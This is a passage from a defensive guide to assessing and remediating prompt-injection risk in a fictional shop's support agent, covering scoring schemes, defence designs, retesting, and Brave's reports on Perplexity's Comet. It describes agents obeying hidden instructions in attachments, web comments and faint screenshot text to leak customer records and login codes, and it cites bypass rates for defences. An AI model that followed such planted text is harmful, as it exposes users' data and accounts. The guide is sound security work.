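OWASP scores ten examples, one for each of its core risks. Nine score between 8.3 and 10.0, but the CVSS scores used in the formula varied much more.

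| Band | Examples by CVSS | Examples by AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

Some of this clustering occurs because OWASP chose serious risks and assumed no effective safeguards, but the formula also contributes. With a factor sum of 6 and a working exploit, the score simplifies to 5.8 + 0.42 × CVSS. Without safeguards, any flaw that an attacker can exploit on the shop's agent would therefore score at least 5.8, and findings with CVSS scores of 1 and 9 would score 6.2 and 9.6.

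The simplified formula also shows that if the assessor scores the factors once for the whole agent, AIVSS ranks equally proven and equally protected findings in the same order as CVSS. OWASP says its method can reorder findings, but this requires factors that differ between findings. AIVSS is therefore more useful to a company comparing similar flaws in 50 agents than to the shop, which has one.

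#### How little proof counts

The threat multiplier applies only to the uplift. When the CVSS score is already high, the uplift is small and evidence hardly matters.

| CVSS | Factor sum | Theoretical flaw | Working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 9 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 7.1 (F1) | 6 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 2.1 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 7.1 |

In the top row, a suspicion and a demonstrated attack are both rated Critical, and OWASP tells readers to ignore differences within a band. The evidence changes the band only in the bottom row, where the flaw does the least harm. A client would want evidence to matter more for the most harmful flaws, since a false alarm about a Critical flaw wastes more resources than one about a minor flaw.

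CVSS doesn't fill this gap. Its Exploit Maturity field describes what attackers have, and an exploit counts as a proof of concept only if it is public. F1's attachment is in a restricted evidence file, so the assessor would have to rate a validated finding as "Unreported". Earlier versions had a separate field, Report Confidence, for how well confirmed a flaw was, but FIRST retired it (*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*).

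#### How much depends on the factors

Self-modification gets 0 in the shop's table because the agent can't change its tools, code or configuration. But in OWASP's example of a poisoned knowledge base, an agent gets a full point for this factor because the content it retrieves alters its context. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether saving notes to memory counts in the same way. If it does, the shop's factor sum rises to 7 and F1 becomes a 9.1, which is Critical.

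The Identity factor can favor a bad design. The shop's agent gets 0 because it always uses one account, but that account can open every customer's record, which is the problem in F2. A good repair would have the agent look up orders under the identity of the customer who wrote in. The Tools factor might then fall to 0.5, but Identity would rise to at least 0.5, so the factor total would be no lower than before even though the design would be safer. F1's own score should still improve, because the repair blocks the attack.

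The method also counts tools and other agents twice. OWASP asks assessors to judge the impact on subsequent systems by everything the agent can reach through its tools and other agents, and then adds points for both. Counting everything the agent can reach also conflicts with FIRST's rule that assessors should include only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal through conversation. OWASP wrongly marks user interaction as required because the attacker has to talk to the assistant, but FIRST's definition of that field covers only people other than the attacker. Correcting the error would raise the example's CVSS score above 2.1. OWASP uses this example to show how much an agent's abilities can raise the severity of a minor flaw.

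#### Arithmetic on a ranking

OWASP describes AIVSS scores as ordinal, meaning that they rank findings without measuring the distance between them, and therefore tells assessors not to average them. But the AIVSS formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10, multiplies the difference and adds the result to the CVSS score, which makes sense only if the distances between CVSS scores are meaningful. CVSS scores are positions in a ranking by experts, and numbering the same ranking differently could change which of two findings gets the higher AIVSS score.

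Because of this flaw, a score of 8.8 deserves no more trust than the word "High". The result can still be useful, since many practical indexes share it.

### OWASP's reasons for its defaults

The default threat multiplier is 0.97, almost the same as for a flaw under active attack. OWASP argues that many attacks on agents are ordinary text and need no technical preparation, and that attackers' own AI agents can turn a published description into a working exploit. This is convincing for F1, since anyone with the attachment could send it. The argument supports treating a demonstrated attack like a real one, but it gives little reason to do the same for flaws that nobody has demonstrated. An assessor who leaves the default in place for a hypothesised risk such as F4 would give it the same multiplier as F1.

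The default mitigation factor is 1 because safeguards for agents are often incomplete, easy to bypass or untested. An assessor who uses a lower value has to show that the safeguards work. This seems right, given how many defences have failed against attackers who adapt.

The lowest mitigation factor is 0.67 because OWASP believes no safeguard can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It describes the number as a provisional value chosen by consensus, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

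Until then, the floor can make scores too high or too low. If a check in the database made F1 impossible, the formula would still give it 5.9, so the assessor should close the finding instead of rescoring it. Strong safeguards also cap every score at 6.7, which is Medium. In another of OWASP's examples, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply, and the score is 9.2. Strong safeguards would lower it to 6.1, although one failure of those safeguards could still cut off the water. OWASP also calls the CVSS score a "risk floor", but F1's 5.9 is below its CVSS score of 7.1.

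### Decision trees

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree instead of a calculated score. The assessor answers a short series of questions, each answer selects a branch, and the last branch gives the action to take. Different stakeholders can use different trees, because a company that writes software makes different decisions from one that runs it.

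A simple tree for the shop might have three questions:

1. Is the finding validated? If not, schedule a test that could settle it.
2. Can a stranger start the attack? If not, repair the weakness in the next planned release.
3. Does it disclose other people's data, or spend money without a firm limit? If so, act today. If not, repair it this month.

F1 ends at "act today", while F3 and F4 end at a test. Evidence comes first in this tree, so it changes the outcome for every finding, however severe. The tree is crude, though. Its second question would delay the repair of a flaw that only staff can exploit, even if that flaw exposed every record. Clients also can't compare results from different trees, and someone has to choose the questions before knowing which answers they will produce.

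OWASP is developing an agent-specific SSVC method to use alongside AIVSS. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of software flaws, recommends adding SSVC analysis to its records where practical, especially when the number of reports grows quickly.

The questions in a borrowed decision tree need checking. An open-source tree for AI flaws, *ai llm triage*, branches on the state of the exploit, the user's role and the type of attack, but not on how much harm the attack does. One of its results is to retrain the model, which a deployer can't do with a rented model.

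### Vendors' own scales

Some companies have written severity scales for flaws in their own AI products. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) rates a prompt injection by its result. An injection that steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions in another user's name, is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click.

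F1 would be Critical on this scale because the agent reads the attachment without anyone clicking. With the illustrative base score, it would be High under both CVSS and AIVSS. Severity labels mean different things on different scales, so a report should never use "Critical" without naming the scale.

Microsoft's scale is a good model because it is quick to apply and focuses on consequences, but it has gaps for a company like the shop. If a customer tricks the agent into an undeserved refund to their own card, the victim is the shop, not another user, so neither rating clearly applies. The scale also doesn't count extracting an agent's standing instructions as a vulnerability. That is sensible if the instructions contain no secrets, but an assessor who finds a password in them should still report it.

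Microsoft also uses these ratings to decide which reports it pays for. Its bounty rules for Copilot required a flaw to be Critical or Important and reproducible on the latest version (Microsoft's programme page). This use may explain why the scale omits harms that matter mainly to a business running an agent.

Security firms have published scales too. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)* combines five weighted scores, and the company says it favours observed evidence over hypothetical worst cases. But the score that covers whether an exploit is theoretical or in active use counts for only 15% of the total, so that distinction can change the result by at most 1.5 points out of 10. If an assessor uses a firm's own scale, the client should ask for the weights and a CVSS score as well.

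### What to report beside the score

The assessor can give a score if the client needs one, but should put three other facts next to it: the evidence status, the success rate, and what the attacker gains from one success. For the shop, the summary might look like this:

| Finding | Evidence status | Success rate | Impact of one success | AIVSS v0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1. Hostile attachment leaks a record | Validated | 12 of 40 runs (18% to 45%) | One customer's record, with no limit on repeat attempts | 8.8, High |
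| F2. Database account reads every customer | Validated | Does not vary | None alone, but exposes every record to anyone who steers the agent | Counted in F1 under Tools |
| F3. Ticket text persists in memory | Partly demonstrated | Not measured | Unknown for other customers | None until tested |
| F4. Attacker takes over the shipping tool | Hypothesised | Not tested | Possibly any action the agent can take | None until tested |

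The success rate and the impact have to appear together because either can mislead on its own. A 1% success rate is reassuring if each success costs the shop $200 and attempts are slow, but alarming if a single success exports the whole customer database.

If F3 and F4 are left without a number, tracking software may sort them to the bottom of the list. Scoring them by the worst outcome the assessor can imagine would probably put F4 above F1 with no evidence that the F4 attack works. It is better to mark both as "needs test" and give each a deadline and an owner.

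The report should also include the inputs to every score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include its vector string, which lists the value of each field in abbreviated form. An assessor using AIVSS should add the threat multiplier, the mitigation factor, and the ten factor values with a reason for each. The shop's engineers can then challenge a particular choice, such as the full point for Tools, rather than the overall score of 8.8.

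## Writing findings and a remediation roadmap engineers can use

The shop now has four findings, each with an evidence status, and a severity score for F1. An engineer who reads them still won't know what to change first or how to show that the change worked. The assessor has to turn the findings into a report that people with different jobs can use.

### The parts of the report

| Part | Main readers | What they use it for |
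|---|---|---|
| Summary, one page | The directors who pay for repairs | Deciding what to fund and what to switch off today |
| Scope and exclusions | Insurers, large customers and the next assessor | Seeing what nobody tested, and why |
| Findings | The engineers who run the affected component | Understanding and repairing each weakness |
| Hypothesised risks | The head of security | Choosing the next tests |
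| Roadmap | The engineering manager | Scheduling the work and checking that it's finished |
| Evidence annex | The retester, and any engineer who disputes a finding | Repeating an attack or checking a result |

The summary should describe harm in the client's terms. For the shop, it might begin: "Anyone with an email address can obtain a customer's record through the support agent. Two changes this week will block the demonstrated attack, and a third within four weeks will remove most of the remaining danger." F3 belongs in the findings, with its status in the heading, because the assessor demonstrated part of the attack. F4 belongs in the section on hypothesised risks.

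AWS lists failing to track findings through to a fix as a common mistake, because the assessment then creates work without making anything safer. The assessor can reduce this risk by writing each roadmap item so that engineers can paste it straight into their issue tracker. AWS also recommends versioned storage, which would show if someone had quietly moved a deadline.

### The record of one finding

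Each finding needs the same ten fields. The table gives their values for F1 and compares the fields with the report schema in OWASP's AIVSS guide, a template meant to let security tools exchange assessments.

| Field | Entry for F1 | Nearest field in the AIVSS schema |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Validated | None; the threat multiplier covers only how mature the exploit is |
| Affected component and version | Customer lookup and email tools, harness 3.4 | An optional version number for the whole system |
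| Attack path | Attachment, model, customer lookup, outgoing email | An optional free-text description |
| Effect | An outsider receives one customer's record per success | The same description, and the CVSS vector |
| Success rate | 12 of 40 runs with one attachment | None; non-determinism scores 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Root cause | The lookup tool opens any record, and the email tool writes to any address | None |
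| Fix | Limit both tools to the customer on the ticket | None; the mitigation factor is a single number |
| Owner | The database lead, by name | None |
| Acceptance test | On one test customer's ticket, the agent can't open another's record or write to any other address, and genuine replies still arrive | None |
| Residual risk | An attacker can still influence what the agent writes to the customer on the ticket | None |

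The schema requires every finding to have an OWASP category, a CVSS score and all ten amplification factors, but the title and description are optional. A record with only an identifier, a category and some numbers would therefore be valid, though an engineer couldn't repair anything from it. The schema also checks only that each number is in the permitted range, although OWASP says it ensures consistent calculation. A file could give all ten factors a full point, report their sum as 2 and still pass.

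The schema allows extra fields, so an assessor whose client needs the AIVSS format can add the missing ones and still produce a valid file. The client should check that its own software displays the added fields.

### Recommendations that someone can test

"Improve guardrails" is a poor recommendation because an engineer could satisfy it by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions. A useful recommendation describes a result that another person can check.

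| Vague | Testable |
|---|---|
| Improve guardrails | The email tool rejects every recipient except the address on file for the customer on the ticket |
| Apply least privilege | While the agent handles customer A's ticket, its database key can read A's record and no other |
| Sanitise the memory | A note saved from A's ticket never enters the model's input on B's ticket |
| Strengthen human oversight | The approval screen takes the amount, card and order from the shop's records and shows no text written by the model |

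A client who has paid for a test of one system needs to know which permission to remove. General recommendations such as least privilege, which Trail of Bits gave at the end of its public account of the Comet audit, suit readers who run many different systems.

Recommendations work well as what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, rules that a program can check against the agent's logs. One of their examples forbids any outside network call after the agent has read a certain class of data, unless the data has been cleaned first. The shop's version might forbid any email after a customer lookup unless the recipient's address belongs to that customer. If the logs don't record which customer's data the agent opened and where each email went, the repair includes adding those fields.

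The acceptance test has to suit the fix. If code enforces the rule, a tester can call the tool directly with awkward inputs, such as a second recipient in the CC field or an address that differs by one letter. If the fix relies on the model's behaviour, the test needs an attacker who adapts and a long series of runs without a failure. Both kinds of test should also check that ordinary tasks still succeed, or an engineer could pass by breaking the email tool.

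### Grouping findings by root cause

If the assessor treats every finding as a separate job, the shop may fix the same weakness twice or fix only a symptom. To find the root cause of F1, the assessor goes through the attack path and asks what would have stopped each step regardless of what the attacker wrote.

| Step in F1 | What would have stopped it | Who controls that |
|---|---|---|
| The harness gave the attachment's text to the model | Not reading attachments | The shop |
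| The model followed the hidden instruction | Better training, some of the time | Mainly the model provider |
| The lookup tool opened a different customer's record | A database key limited to the customer on the ticket | The shop |
| The email tool sent the record to a stranger | A limit on recipients | The shop |

The lookup step is the weakness that F2 describes, so one repair addresses both findings. In the coverage table, five paths lead to another customer's record and five lead to data leaving the shop. A limited database key closes the first five and leaves little data to steal through the other five. It helps with ten of the 20 paths, including five that the assessor hadn't had time to test. A filter for hostile attachments would have affected only the four attachment paths.

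F3 has partly the same cause, although it looks like a separate problem. Nothing in the harness reliably records whose ticket the agent is working on, so the database, the email tool and the memory can't use that information. Once code in the harness attaches the customer's identity to each ticket, all three can use it to enforce limits.

Grouping can go too far. "Prompt injection" is a root cause of almost everything in the report, but too broad to help anyone decide what to change. Each finding should keep its own acceptance test, since a shared repair may work for the database and fail for the memory. If one mistake in matching tickets to customers could reopen several findings, the shop has good reason to keep the limit on email recipients as a second safeguard.

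### Kinds of fix

| Fix | How it works | How well it holds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a capability | The agent no longer has the tool or the input | Ends every attack that needs it | Staff do that work, or nobody does |
| Narrow credentials | Another system refuses requests outside a smaller permission | Holds even if an attacker controls the model's output; leaves abuse within the permission | Engineering work on identity |
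| Separate untrusted reading from privileged action | The model that reads strangers' text can't choose what the agent does | Stops new actions; the text can still corrupt the content of permitted ones | A redesign, and failures on tasks that nobody can plan in advance |
| Fixed checks on tool calls | Code compares each request with written rules | Strong where a rule can describe the harm | Rules need upkeep and block some genuine work |
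| Human approval | A person confirms the action | Depends on what the person sees and how often they have to decide | Delay and staff time |
| Filters and model training | A model recognises hostile text or resists it | Lowers the success rate; attackers who adapt often get through | False alarms; the client can't retrain a rented model |
| Monitoring | Alarms and logs reveal misuse | Prevents nothing by itself, but can stop a repeat | Somebody has to respond |

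An assessor should usually start at the top of the table and move down only when a fix would be too great a burden for the client. The first four kinds of fix can work even when the attacker has completely fooled the model. Human approval can too, but only if the approver sees reliable information.

#### Designs that limit data flow

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that approach this goal. Several would suit parts of the shop's agent:

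- In an action selector, the model picks from a fixed list, such as "send this customer the status of their latest order", and never sees the result. Code fills in a template. Hostile text in a shipping result then has no model to influence, but any request that the engineers didn't foresee fails.
- In plan-then-execute, the agent commits to its steps before it reads outside material. A hostile shipping result can't add a refund to the plan, though it can change what the reply says.
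- In map-reduce, a separate model without tools reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. It could tell the agent whether a photo shows a broken vase. A hostile attachment could produce the wrong answer but nothing else.
- In the dual-model design, one model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools. The planning model handles the results as sealed variables, so it can pass an address to a tool without seeing it.

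The other two designs are context minimisation, which removes the user's message before the model writes its answer, and code-then-execute. CaMeL, the best-known example of code-then-execute, extends the dual-model design. Its planning model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the security rules before each tool call.

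According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kinds CaMeL was built to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Losing seven percentage points of task completion seems acceptable for that much protection.

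The drawback was much greater on harder tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, each with at least one genuine instruction in outside material, such as a login request on a checkout page. The table shows some of their results with GPT-4o.

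| Defence | Kind | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Progent | Checks on tool calls | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Plan, with checks on changes to it | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Program written in advance | 0% | 0% | 0% |

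CaMeL stopped every attack but also failed every task, which shows that a design can look secure because the agent has stopped being useful. GPT-4o is an old model, and Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25% of tasks without an attack. The researchers had also told the agents never to ask for confirmation, and Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL relies on the user's approval when a document has to determine the action. The result therefore doesn't show how many tasks CaMeL would complete with a person available.

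Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about which tools and inputs the task needs. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to bypass it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the agent completed only 27% of its tasks under attack, down from 45%, and made about 15 times as many model calls. Task completion didn't fall for banking, but it fell from 48% to 21% for workplace messaging.

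These figures are encouraging about security, but they are rather weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues work for a security firm that builds tools of this kind, their paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and they used one small model with a single style of adaptive attack. They acknowledge that the attack's disguise may have made the agent less likely to obey it. In Progent, a language model also writes the rules, so an attacker could try to manipulate that model. The shop's engineers could avoid this weakness by writing the rules by hand.

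Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One queried a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the text as untrusted, but the coordinator included it in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed private data to an outsider.

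Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark they built for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the new channels. The small gap between the last two figures could mislead a buyer, since separate protection had already failed against the tailored attack. The remedy made agents less useful, but only modestly so with the most capable models they tried. If the shipping partner's tool turns out to be an agent, the shop should ask how it separates instructions from untrusted data.

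How much such a design would limit the shop's agent depends on how predictable the shop's tickets are. The agent can plan its response to "Where is my parcel?" in advance, but not to "Please follow the courier's instructions in the attached letter", because it has to read the letter first. The engineers could take 100 old tickets and count how many the agent could handle with a plan made before it opened any attachment.

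These designs also usually treat the user's request as trustworthy, but at the shop that request is an email from a stranger. A fixed plan would protect the agent from a malicious attachment but not from a malicious message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recognise this problem in their example of a retailer's chatbot and suggest preventing the model from accessing any other customer's data during the session, which is the database repair the shop needs anyway.

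#### Filters and model training

Filters are quick to install and need no redesign. They catch crude attacks, which may be most of what a small shop receives, and a blocked message can alert staff to an attempted attack. They can also help with harms that checks on actions miss, such as a poisoned help article that makes the agent give customers dangerous advice. Narisetty and colleagues favour fixed checks but concede that filters and training have value as one layer of several.

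The main objection is that attackers can keep trying until something works. Even if a filter cut F1's success rate from 30% to 3%, someone who sent 100 independent attachments would still have about a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who adapts would probably need fewer, since adaptive attacks beat most of the defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* over 90% of the time.

Better-trained models have a similar limit. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% of the time with 100. The shop can still reduce its risk by choosing a newer, more resistant model.

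Filters can also discard material that the agent needs. In the test by Li and colleagues, the agent failed many tasks under attack with PromptGuard2 because the filter discarded the entire tool result whenever it detected an injection. The agent did even worse with ProtectAI's filter because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

A filter is worth installing if it is cheap and its false alarms are tolerable, but it should not be a reason to close a validated finding when a check in code is possible. A director who hears that the shop "now has an AI firewall" may well postpone the database repair.

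#### Approval and monitoring

Human approval can fail because people get tired. If the shop's staff had to approve 200 emails a day at 30 seconds each, it would take them an hour and 40 minutes, and they might soon stop reading carefully. Approvers also can't see some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of data hidden in an email as characters that don't appear on screen. Approval works better for rare, expensive actions with a few facts to check, such as refunds above $200. The shop can measure how well approval works by adding some requests with the wrong card to the queue and counting how many the staff reject.

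An alarm that goes off whenever the agent opens two customers' records on one ticket could prevent a second leak, though monitoring can't retrieve a record that has already left the shop. Speed isn't a good reason to avoid detailed logs. In one test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and recording it in a tamper-evident log added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, too little for a customer waiting for an email to notice.

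### The shop's roadmap

The real roadmap would name a person in each owner's cell. The effort figures are invented, like the shop.

| Deadline | Change | Finding | Owner | Effort | Depends on | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Stop passing attachments to the model; staff read them | F1 | Support manager | 2 hours, then daily staff time | Enough staff | A marked phrase in each accepted file type never enters the model's input |
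| 3 days | Send email only to the address on file for the customer on the ticket | F1 | Messaging engineer | 1 day | Code that matches each ticket to a customer | Other addresses fail, including in the copy line; a genuine reply arrives |
| 1 week | Test whether one customer's note affects another's conversation | F3 | Assessor | Half a day | A clean staging copy | A recorded result, whichever way it goes |
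| 4 weeks | Limit the database key to the customer on the ticket | F1, F2 | Database lead | 8 days | The same matching code | On A's ticket, requests for B's record fail through the agent and directly; A's succeed |
| 6 weeks | Commission a test with a harmless altered version of the shipping tool | F4 | Head of security | 1 tester-day | The partner's written agreement | The tester records whether the harness loaded it |
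| 3 months | Redesign the memory | F3 | Harness lead | 5 weeks | The F3 test and the matching code | A's note never enters the model's input on B's ticket; staff can find and delete it |

The two changes in the first week are crude, but F1 works now and anyone can attempt it. The limit on recipients has to use the address that the shop already holds for the customer. Letting the agent reply only to whoever wrote in wouldn't stop F1, because the attacker is the person who wrote in. Even with the stricter rule, an attacker who has bought from the shop before has an address on file, and the agent could send another customer's record there. Switching off attachments blocks the demonstrated version of that attack, but someone might still find an email text that works, so neither change can replace the database repair.

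The database repair works as follows:

1. When a ticket arrives, the harness matches the sender's address to a customer before the model reads anything.
2. The harness obtains a temporary key that carries that customer's identity.
3. The database checks the identity in the key and returns only that customer's record, whatever the model requests.
4. The key expires when the agent finishes the ticket.

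Someone can forge a sender's address, so the match doesn't prove who wrote the email. But if the limit on recipients stays in force, the reply goes to the real customer, not the forger. Together, the two limits remove most of the harm from F1 and F2. An attacker who broke into the harness could still request keys for anyone, and the finding's residual risk should include this. Some genuine customers will also have trouble, such as people who write from a new address or ask about a gift that someone else ordered. The harness can pass their tickets to staff.

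Temporary measures need an end condition, or a busy manager may switch attachments back on because customers complain. The shop should restore attachments only after the database repair has passed its acceptance test and the original F1 attack has failed again. It might restore them in the map-reduce form, where a separate model can answer only a few fixed questions about each file.

The engineers test F3 before the redesign because half a day's work could change a five-week job. If the test shows that one customer's note alters another's conversation, the shop should switch the memory off until the redesigned version is ready. If not, the memory can stay on while the engineers separate each customer's notes, replace free text with fixed fields such as preferred language, and give every note an expiry date.

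F4 gets a test instead of a fix because nobody yet knows which protection is missing, and a day of testing would show that. The configuration already shows that updates to the shipping tool take effect without approval, so an engineer might reasonably suggest freezing the tool at its current version. That works if the tool runs on the shop's own servers, although the shop would then have to install the partner's security updates by hand. If the tool runs on the partner's servers, the shop can detect a change to the tool's description but can't freeze the code behind it.

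### Dividing the work

The shop can make every repair in its roadmap for F1 and F2 without outside help. The report should say so, because the shop may be tempted to wait for a better model instead. Requests to other companies go in a separate list, each with a deadline and a fallback the shop will use if the company refuses.

| Party | What the report can ask for | What the shop can do if it refuses |
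|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Notice before a model changes, and the option to stay on a fixed version | Log the reported version and repeat the acceptance tests on a schedule |
| Shipping partner | Results in fixed fields, notice of new versions, and permission for the F4 test | Extract the status and date in code and discard the rest |
| Email and payment companies | Limits on recipients and spending in the shop's account | Enforce the limits in the shop's own tools |

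Nian and colleagues describe responsibility for an agent's action as a chain that can run from the user through the agent and its tools to an outside service. A log often records only the last link. To get the partner to repair something, the shop has to show that the hostile text came from the partner's tool, so it should log the source and version of every result the agent reads.

### Accepting what remains

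Some risk will remain after the repairs. OWASP lists the usual options: reduce the risk, transfer it (to an insurer, for example), avoid it by dropping a function, or accept it within a set tolerance. It says elevated risks should be accepted "at the appropriate organizational level" and recommends a governance board and a classification committee. A large bank may need both, but one named person is better in a small company, where a committee mostly makes it harder to tell who decided.

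That person needs authority over whatever the shop could lose and the power to switch the agent off. The product manager is a bad choice because they are responsible for the launch date. The assessor shouldn't sign either, because they wouldn't bear the loss.

The person can decide properly only if the statement gives a specific harm and a limit. "Some residual prompt injection risk remains" has neither. For refunds, the shop's statement might read:

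"A customer may still persuade the agent to pay an undeserved refund of up to $200. Four half-day tests found no way to do this, but they don't rule it out. A cap in the payment account limits total losses to $1,000 a day. This acceptance ends in six months, or earlier if the model, the refund tool or the cap changes, or if anyone gets such a refund."

If the finance director thinks $1,000 a day is too much, they can refuse to sign, and the shop then has to lower the cap or require approval for every refund. The director should be more reluctant to accept a risk to customers' records, because the harm would fall on customers, who had no say in the decision.

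## Retesting, disclosure and how long a result stays valid

Four weeks after the report, the shop's database lead says the new key is live and asks the assessor to mark F1 as fixed. The assessor shouldn't do so until a retest confirms that the fix works. In a retest, the assessor repeats the original attacks on the repaired agent, tries new variants, and checks that the agent can still do its job.

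### The retest procedure

1. Record the new configuration and confirm that the fix is on the live system as well as the staging copy.
2. On the staging copy, run the original attack with the fix switched off. If the attack no longer works, something else has changed, perhaps the provider's model, and the fix may deserve no credit.
3. Switch the fix on and run the attack at least as many times as in the first test.
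4. Try variants with different wording, file types and positions for the hostile text, and send some through other inputs. Then give a tester who knows how the fix works a set amount of time to get round it.
5. Run the acceptance test from the roadmap and the same ordinary customer questions as before the fix.
6. Record the finding as closed, reduced or open.

A finding is closed if the attacks fail, the acceptance test passes, and the fix would hold even if an attacker fooled the model completely. It counts as reduced if the harm is rarer or smaller but still possible. In that case, the record should give the new success rate and its upper limit. The finding stays open if the attack works about as well as before, if the fix never reached the live system, or if the fix breaks so much ordinary work that the operator will soon remove it.

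Under these definitions, a fix that relies on the model or a filter can only reduce a finding. Suppose the shop had bought a filter for hostile attachments instead of repairing the database, and the F1 attachment then failed in all 40 runs. If its true success rate were still 30%, the chance of 40 straight failures would be less than one in a million, so the filter clearly lowers the rate. But the result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 7.2%, and it covers only this attachment, which the filter's maker may have used to tune the filter. A small edit might get the attack past the filter, just as corrected spelling changed the result for Trail of Bits.

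The database key is much easier to check. The retester opens a ticket as test customer A, takes the temporary key that the harness issues, and counts the records that key gives access to, which should be one. No attachment can change that number, because the database never reads the attachment.

| | Filter on attachments | Key limited to the customer on the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Send the original attachment 40 times | Request other customers' records through the agent and directly |
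| Result | No leaks | The database refuses every request |
| What could still go wrong | A different text gets through | The harness issues the wrong customer's key, or another route to the records exists |
| Status of F1 | Reduced | Closed, once the retester has checked those two possibilities |

The retester looks for another route to customer records by trying the old key, which the shop should have revoked, and by searching for copies of the records in places such as a search index or the agent's logs. The retester checks how the harness issues keys by sending tickets from an unknown address, from an address that two customers share, and as a customer who quotes someone else's order number. The retester also checks that a key stops working after its ticket closes.

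Hypothesised risks such as F4 can't go through this procedure because there is no attack to repeat. The planned test with an altered shipping tool will either strengthen the evidence for F4 or give the shop a reason to lower its priority.

The client should pay for the retest as part of the original contract. Otherwise, a manager who has just paid for the repairs may skip the retest and rely on the engineers' assurance that the repairs worked.

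### Brave's retests of Comet

Perplexity launched its Comet browser in July 2025, about three months after Trail of Bits had audited it. Within weeks, the rival browser maker Brave found that Comet's assistant still obeyed instructions hidden in web pages. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which a user asked the assistant to summarise a Reddit page that had hidden instructions in a comment. The assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in their Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the account.

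| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged it and installed a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retested and found the fix incomplete |
| 13 August | Brave retested again, and the flaw appeared to be fixed |
| 20 August | Brave published the details |
| Later | Brave found that Comet was still open to this kind of attack, and reported it again |

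According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications told the press, "This vulnerability is fixed", and said the company had worked with Brave to repair it. This may be true of the attack in the demonstration, but Brave's later finding concerned "the kind of attack described", which is broader. If the companies had recorded separate results for the original attack and for its variants, readers could tell whether they disagreed.

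Brave competes with Perplexity, so it had a reason to publicise the flaw. But its later update corrected its own retest of 13 August, which makes the account more believable. The post does not give the number of attempts for either retest, so readers cannot judge how reliable the clean result on 13 August was.

On 1 October Brave reported another route to the same weakness. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a page with faint blue text that people could hardly see against its yellow background. When a user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet extracted the text and the model treated it as instructions. A retest of the August flaw that used only web page text would have missed this, so the retester should also send variants through other inputs.

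The public accounts don't show whether Perplexity's repairs after the April audit were incomplete or whether Brave found something new. But both teams started from a user asking Comet to summarize a hostile page, so a buyer who had seen only the audit shouldn't have assumed that Comet was safe three months later.

### What makes a report stale

An assessment describes one configuration of the agent. Different changes to it affect different parts of the report, so the client doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment after each one.

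| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every success rate, and every path that only the model's resistance kept closed | Attacks and ordinary tasks |
| New instructions or filters | The same results | Attacks and ordinary tasks |
| New or updated tool | Paths that use the tool, and possibly others, because its description goes into the model's input | Inventory, tool checks and a sample of old attacks |
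| Wider permission | The severity of every finding that involves it, and any closure that relied on the old limit | Direct permission checks |
| New data source | The claim that the coverage table is complete | Tests of the new paths |
| Real incident or newly published technique | Paths that survived older attacks | The new technique on those paths |

For example, if the shop lets its agent read product reviews, the coverage table gains four untested direct paths. If the provider replaces the model, the 12-in-40 result for F1 no longer describes the live agent, but the limit on the database key still holds.

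The shop can handle many of these changes itself if the assessor leaves it a set of regression tests, which are tests that engineers rerun after each change to see whether an old fault has returned. The set would contain:

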